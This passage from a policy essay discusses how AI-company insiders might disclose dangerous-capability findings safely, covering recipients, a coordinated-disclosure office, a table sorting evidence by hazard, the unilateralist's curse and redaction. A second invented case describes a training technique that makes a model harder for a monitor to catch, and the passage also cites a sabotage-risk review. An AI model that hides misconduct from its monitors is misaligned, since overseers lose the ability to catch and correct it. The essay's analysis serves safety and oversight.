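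The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

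None of the four layers gives employees a right to approach the auditor. If companies added that right, the auditor could be a useful recipient. It would already have permission to see confidential records and could check an employee's claim against them. It would then report to the board committee, which can act faster than a court if it wants to.

People in the auditing trade have doubts about the plan. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could profit from rules that favour established companies. But the worry is reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one.

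### Asking an expert without sharing secrets

Some insiders may need advice before they need someone to disclose to. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, runs Third Opinion, a service for people who are unsure whether something they have seen is serious. They ask independent experts a question anonymously, without sharing confidential facts. They and the initiative choose the experts together.

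For example, an insider could ask whether it is normal to release a model before the biology tests are finished. An expert could answer without knowing the company or the model, and without receiving any hazardous information. The insider might learn that the practice is common, or that it is alarming enough to report. But the expert would have only the insider's description and could not confirm it. A very specific question could also give away an idea or identify the company, so some questions are unsuitable for this service.

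### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), the policy researcher Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a single office to receive evidence that a model can do something dangerous. The proposal adapts the way security researchers report software flaws, and would work roughly like this:

1. A developer, an evaluator or another "finder" discovers the capability and reports it to the office, which they call the coordinator.
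2. The coordinator judges how serious and urgent the report is.
3. It sends the important reports to "defenders", such as government agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.
4. The defenders investigate further and respond, ideally before the capability becomes widely available.

This would provide the system for restricted sharing that was missing in the bird flu dispute. A coordinator could send a biological procedure to a few specialists and tell everyone else only which precautions to take. LawAI similarly argues for a single government office experienced in handling AI security information, partly because it would reassure companies worried about their trade secrets.

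No American office does the whole job yet. CAISI does some of the testing, and California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. But SB 53 does not name that office among the recipients to whom employees can make protected reports, so an employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law would be safer going to the Attorney General.

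A clearing house would also collect the most dangerous findings from every company in one place, giving spies good reason to attack it. It could reduce that risk by storing only a description of each capability and leaving the procedure with the finder.

### What if the recipient is insecure, slow or on the company's side?

Governments lose secrets too. In 2015 the US government's personnel agency revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. An insider who sends a hazardous file to an official creates another copy, and the official may forward it to people the insider has never heard of.

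An insider often doesn't need to hand over the file. They can describe it and say who holds it, and an agency with the power to demand documents can then get it from the company or inspect it there. This is safer, but it gives the company a chance to deny that the file exists, and it works only if the agency acts on the tip.

The recipient may not act for a long time. Senator Fulbright had parts of the Pentagon Papers for more than a year and published nothing. SB 53 requires a large developer to send monthly updates to an employee who uses its internal channel, but sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond to a report. Ganz and Koch want agencies to follow the EU's timetable, which allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give a substantive reply. The best open-weight model takes about three months to catch up with the best public closed one, so an agency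 that meets this timetable could still respond too late for some dangers. If there is an immediate threat to life, an insider would need an authority that can respond within hours.

A recipient may also sympathise with the company. The Trump administration wants AI companies to police themselves, and in August 2026 it refused to publish its framework for evaluating new models after reviewing it with several of the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The administration may have had security reasons for the secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials who learn of a danger will press the company to fix it.

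One response is to report to two authorities with different loyalties, such as a state attorney general and a federal agency, so that neither can quietly suppress the matter. This doubles the number of places the evidence could leak from, so it makes most sense for scores, emails and a description of the danger. In Europe, an insider who believes the authority is colluding with the company can go to the press and keep the law's protection, but an AI company's employee in the United States who does the same usually loses it.

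## What would a careful disclosure contain?

An insider who has found suitable recipients must still decide what each of them should see. In an invented case, an AI company asks 60 beginners to plan part of the work behind a biological weapon with help from a new model, and another 60 to do the same with only a search engine. Experts pass 27 plans from the first group and 9 from the second. The company has promised in its published safety framework not to use a model with such a result, even internally, until an outside team has tested the safeguards. The safety team objects, managers overrule it, and about 2,000 employees get the model without its usual biology filters.

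### Sorting the evidence

For each item, the insider can ask how much it adds to a reader's reasons for believing the claim, how much it would help an imitator, and whether a safer item would prove the same point. The second question follows *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), which recommends disclosing hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

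| Item | Adds to belief | Adds to an imitator's ability | Safer item | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promise in the published framework | Shows which rule the company broke | Nothing | None needed | The public |
| Both groups' scores and the type of test | A lot | Almost nothing | None | The public |
| The dated email overruling the safety team | A lot | Nothing, without its attachments | A summary, but the company could deny it more easily | The public, without attachments or junior employees' names |
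| How many staff have the model, and that it has no filters | Shows the scale of the danger | A little, for a thief choosing a target | A round number | The public, in round numbers |
| The full test report, with questions and marking scheme | A lot, for an expert | Some, because it shows what a good plan contains | The scores | A trusted recipient |
| A note on which step the model helps with most | Some, for a biosecurity specialist | A lot | The scores | A trusted recipient who works on biosecurity |
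| Gaps in the monitoring of staff | Some | A lot, for a thief or a dishonest employee | A statement that gaps exist | A trusted recipient who can get them closed |
| The model's best answers | Some, for an expert | A great deal | A new test by a government evaluator | No one |
| The prompts that produced those answers | Little | A great deal | The same new test | No one |
| The model weights | Little beyond what a new test would add | Nearly everything | The same new test | No one |

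The public can safely learn that the model is dangerous, because companies already publish similar findings. Anthropic has said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, can significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. In the invented case, the main news is that managers knew the result and broke a promise, and almost all the evidence for that is harmless to publish.

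The framework matters as much as the email, because without it the email shows only that managers and the safety team disagreed. Real frameworks are often less helpful than the invented one. Stelling and colleagues found that they tend not to make clear who makes the final decision or can veto it, and noted that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under California's SB 53.

The public also needs to know what type of test was used, because different tests can give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners who used AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as beginners who had only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 beginners did physical laboratory work, and 5.2% of those with AI models completed it, compared with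 6.6% of those with the internet. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the models are now well over a year old. Still, "serious help" could describe an improvement on computer-based tasks that would not occur in physical laboratory work.

The short note about the most useful step may be more dangerous than the whole test report. Lewis and colleagues argue that when a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most hazardous. An imitator would learn from the note where other people get stuck and that a model can get them past that point.

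Withholding the model's answers from everyone is the most debatable choice in the table, because an expert might want to read them before calling the model dangerous. But a government evaluator could test the model on secure equipment and get its own answers, and a regulator could demand the company's records. There would be a case for sharing the answers only if both refused to act, and then only with one official who had the authority and facilities to hold them. There would still be no case for publishing them. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* shows a model's answer partly hidden by grey bars, but that proves little more than that the model answered.

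Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend a similar division for companies that report on their own internal models, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and outside evaluators. They note that describing how a company trains a model to behave well seldom exposes a specific weakness, but describing its monitoring might. They add that SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An official who received the insider's report could check whether the company's latest summary mentioned the test.

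The table sorts items by hazard and not by legal risk. An American employee who published even the harmless ones could lose their job.

### What the public would read

A statement based on the first four items could be short:

> In March the company finished testing whether its newest model helps people plan a biological weapon. Experts passed the plans of 27 out of 60 beginners who used the model, and 9 out of 60 who used only a search engine. The test was on paper, so it does not show that a beginner could make a weapon. In its published framework, the company says it will not use a model with this result, even internally, until an outside team has tested the safeguards. On 2 April a senior manager overruled the safety team by email. No outside team had tested the safeguards by that date. About 2,000 employees now have the model, without biology filters. This statement leaves out the test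 questions, the model's answers and the steps it helped with, because they could help someone make a weapon. The state Attorney General has been told which report contains the results. The writer worked on the test, owns shares in the company, did not attend the managers' meeting and does not know all their reasons. If an outside team did test the safeguards before 2 April, the company can show this by naming the team and the date.

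The scores differ by 30 percentage points, with a range of roughly 14 to 46 points once chance is taken into account. Readers still have to trust that the test took place. But the company would have to answer a specific claim, and the last sentence gives it an easy way to prove the writer wrong.

### When the danger is the training technique

In a second invented case, a company finds a training technique that improves its model but also makes the model better at hiding misconduct. To measure this, staff train two versions of the model that differ only in whether the technique is used. A monitor catches 85 of 100 rule violations by the version trained without it and 41 of 100 by the version trained with it. The safety team wants to drop the technique, but managers decide to keep it.

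The insider can publish the technique's effect without describing the technique. A description would help prove the claim, but a competitor could use it to copy the technique. The two catch rates, the fact that the versions differed in only one respect, and the managers' decision would show that a change in training had made the model much harder to monitor. The insider would give the technique's name and a general description to a trusted recipient, who could check that the comparison was fair. No one would get the detailed settings, because the recipient could judge the comparison without them.

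METR has criticised a company's training in a similar way. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because it was similar to the previous model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) replied that the changes in scale and training might be too large for that argument to give strong reassurance. METR based this partly on private information and did not describe the changes. Readers could see which argument METR considered weak without learning how to train a model, but they had to rely on METR's judgement.

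The insider should probably also leave out how much the technique improves the model, since that would make a competitor look for it. Lewis and colleagues give two examples of warnings that had this effect. Japan began developing biological weapons after other powers renounced them in the Geneva Protocol, which suggested that the weapons were useful, and American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Without this information, however, readers can't weigh the managers' reasons for keeping the technique.

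Sometimes even describing the effect reveals the technique, for example if only one known idea could plausibly cause it. The insider would then have to give everything to the trusted recipient and let the recipient decide what to tell the public. This is slower, and the public won't learn anything if the recipient fails to act.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several employees will usually know about the same item, and any one of them could publish it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a well-meaning group whose members can each act alone. If the action would be harmful, most of them may realise this, but the person who most underestimates the harm will go ahead. The group therefore acts too often, even if nobody in it is reckless.

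Suppose 20 insiders know of a hazardous item, each would publish it if they thought it was safe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking so. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. With 5 insiders the chance is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. The real risk is lower if most employees would never publish anything, but hundreds of people may have access to an internal report.

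Colleagues are unlikely to err independently, because they have similar training and hear the same reassurances. Suppose instead that nine out of ten hazardous items look dangerous to everyone, but the tenth looks safe to half the staff. Each insider still misjudges 5% of hazardous items on average. But the chance that at least one of the 20 releases a given hazardous item falls to about 10%, because they make their mistakes on the same few items.

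A second qualified reader can reduce the risk, but how much depends on whether the reader makes the same mistakes as the insider. The table assumes that readers are as fallible as insiders and that an item is disclosed only if both an insider and a reader think it is safe.

| Chance that at least one of 20 insiders releases the item | No second reader | A different reader for each insider | One reader for all 20 |
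|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 64% | 5% | 3% |
| Everyone tends to misjudge the same items | 10% | 10% | 5% |

If everyone misjudges the same items, giving each insider a different reader barely helps, because among 20 pairs, both people will nearly always be wrong in at least one. A machine-learning engineer who wants a second opinion on a biology test should therefore ask a biosecurity specialist rather than another engineer. An insider who keeps asking new readers until one approves loses most of the benefit of a second opinion.

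Bostrom and colleagues warn that consulting other people can spread the hazardous information. The insider can limit this risk by showing the reader only the draft meant for the public. If hazardous information was left in the draft by mistake, only one more person will have seen it, rather than the whole public.

They also suggest that anyone about to act alone discount their own judgement by imagining that they are the most optimistic member of the group and asking whether the action would still look worthwhile. Another option is to defer to an institution or a majority vote, but this is difficult for an AI insider because the institution may be the company and the voters may own shares in it.

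Ellsberg is an awkward case for this advice. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the Pentagon Papers, he would probably have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the problem and admit it is not at all clear that more conformity would have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in arguing against them. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society often catches individual mistakes, as when drug trials reject a harmful molecule that looked promising to one researcher. He considers the curse most serious where such protection is missing, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he thought future AI would involve all three.

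An insider can apply the advice to each item separately. Publishing the email by mistake would embarrass some managers, and the company could respond, whereas publishing the model's answers by mistake could help someone kill a large number of people, and nobody could undo it. An insider who takes the curse seriously can therefore be cautious about the answers and still expose misconduct by publishing the email.

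Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which too many reviewers block safe items. If 20 people each had a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a safe item, they would block it 64% of the time. One or two well-chosen readers are better than a committee in which each member has a veto.

### Could harmless pieces add up to a hazard?

An insider could check each sentence of a statement separately and still publish something dangerous. Suppose the insider writes in one sentence that the company consulted a specialist in March, and in another names the specialist's university. If the university's website lists only one person in that field, who studies a single virus, readers could work out which virus the test was about even though the statement never names it.

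Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) considers it uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but points out that people usually use it as an argument. It can justify withholding almost anything, since any fact might reveal something when combined with others. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for classifying American government information, is stricter. It lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items only if together they reveal an additional connection that meets the usual standard for classification and that the items do not reveal separately.

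The insider can use a similar test. The second reader, who has seen only the draft, uses public sources to try to work out what it leaves out. If the reader succeeds, the insider removes the detail that made this possible. In the example, removing the university would probably be enough, and the statement would lose nothing important. If nobody can name a harmful combination, the mere possibility of one is a weak reason to withhold the whole statement.

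This test can't account for what other people publish later. A second insider might release details that are harmless alone but dangerous when combined with the first disclosure. Anyone planning a disclosure therefore needs to read earlier ones. Repeating public information can also add to the danger. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits some citations because each new reference makes dangerous technical details a little easier to find.

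### Would heavy redaction let the company deny everything?

Heavily redacted documents may not convince many people. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016), in *Classified or Coverup?*, tested this with documents about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank, but conspiracy theorists believed a navy missile had hit the plane. About 2,500 people read either official documents supporting the fuel tank explanation, the same documents with black boxes added over blank spaces so that no text was hidden, or recipes. On a scale from 1 to 6, belief in a conspiracy averaged 2.32 among those who read the documents without boxes, 2.52 among those who read them with boxes, and 2.60 among those who read recipes. The boxes therefore cancelled most of the documents' effect.

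The difference was small, and the experiment involved a government defending itself. Readers might react differently to an employee accusing a company, and might blame the company for the gaps. A second experiment gave similar results, and the researchers did not think this was because the redactions were left unexplained. An insider should still explain what is missing, because specialists and officials can use the explanation, but it may not reassure everyone else.

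The draft statement avoids this problem by leaving all the dangerous material out of the text and noting the omission once. Under Executive Order 13526, officials should similarly put classified material in a separate addendum, where practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document.

The company can still deny the claim, but particular scores and a dated email are harder to deny than a general accusation. An official can ask for the email, and a hash commitment or an expert reader can support parts of the evidence that the public never sees. If the company denies the scores, it can publish its own, which would give readers two specific accounts to compare. But a confident denial may succeed if nobody with access to the records investigates.

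### Can a company call anything embarrassing a hazard?

The company in the first case might say that the email is too dangerous to publish. It might believe this, since companies have good reasons to be careful about anything connected with biological weapons. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge improper secrecy and directs agencies to protect them from retribution. It does not bind AI companies, but they can adopt such rules for their own documents.

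Written rules also don't stop people from exaggerating the danger, and Griswold's predictions about the Pentagon Papers show how badly an official can misjudge it. So someone independent has to read the redacted text. METR did this for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the redaction was fair given the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

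Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and add little to public understanding. But one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and METR thought Anthropic could have published part of another with little harm. It also thought the public safety label should have mentioned operational security. These criticisms are mild, but Anthropic had invited the review, and a company with something to hide might not have invited one.

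Withholding information in good faith can also keep people from learning that a danger is smaller than it looks. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep anyone from using it to make the toxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, as Lewis and colleagues recount. Giving the sequence to a few of those laboratories in confidence might have settled the question sooner.

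A company that calls a document hazardous should therefore be able to tell an independent reader who could misuse it, and how. The company could easily explain this for the model's answers, but it would struggle to name anyone who could use the email without its attachments to cause harm. The insider should have to meet the same standard, because someone with no evidence could also use "too dangerous to publish" as an excuse.
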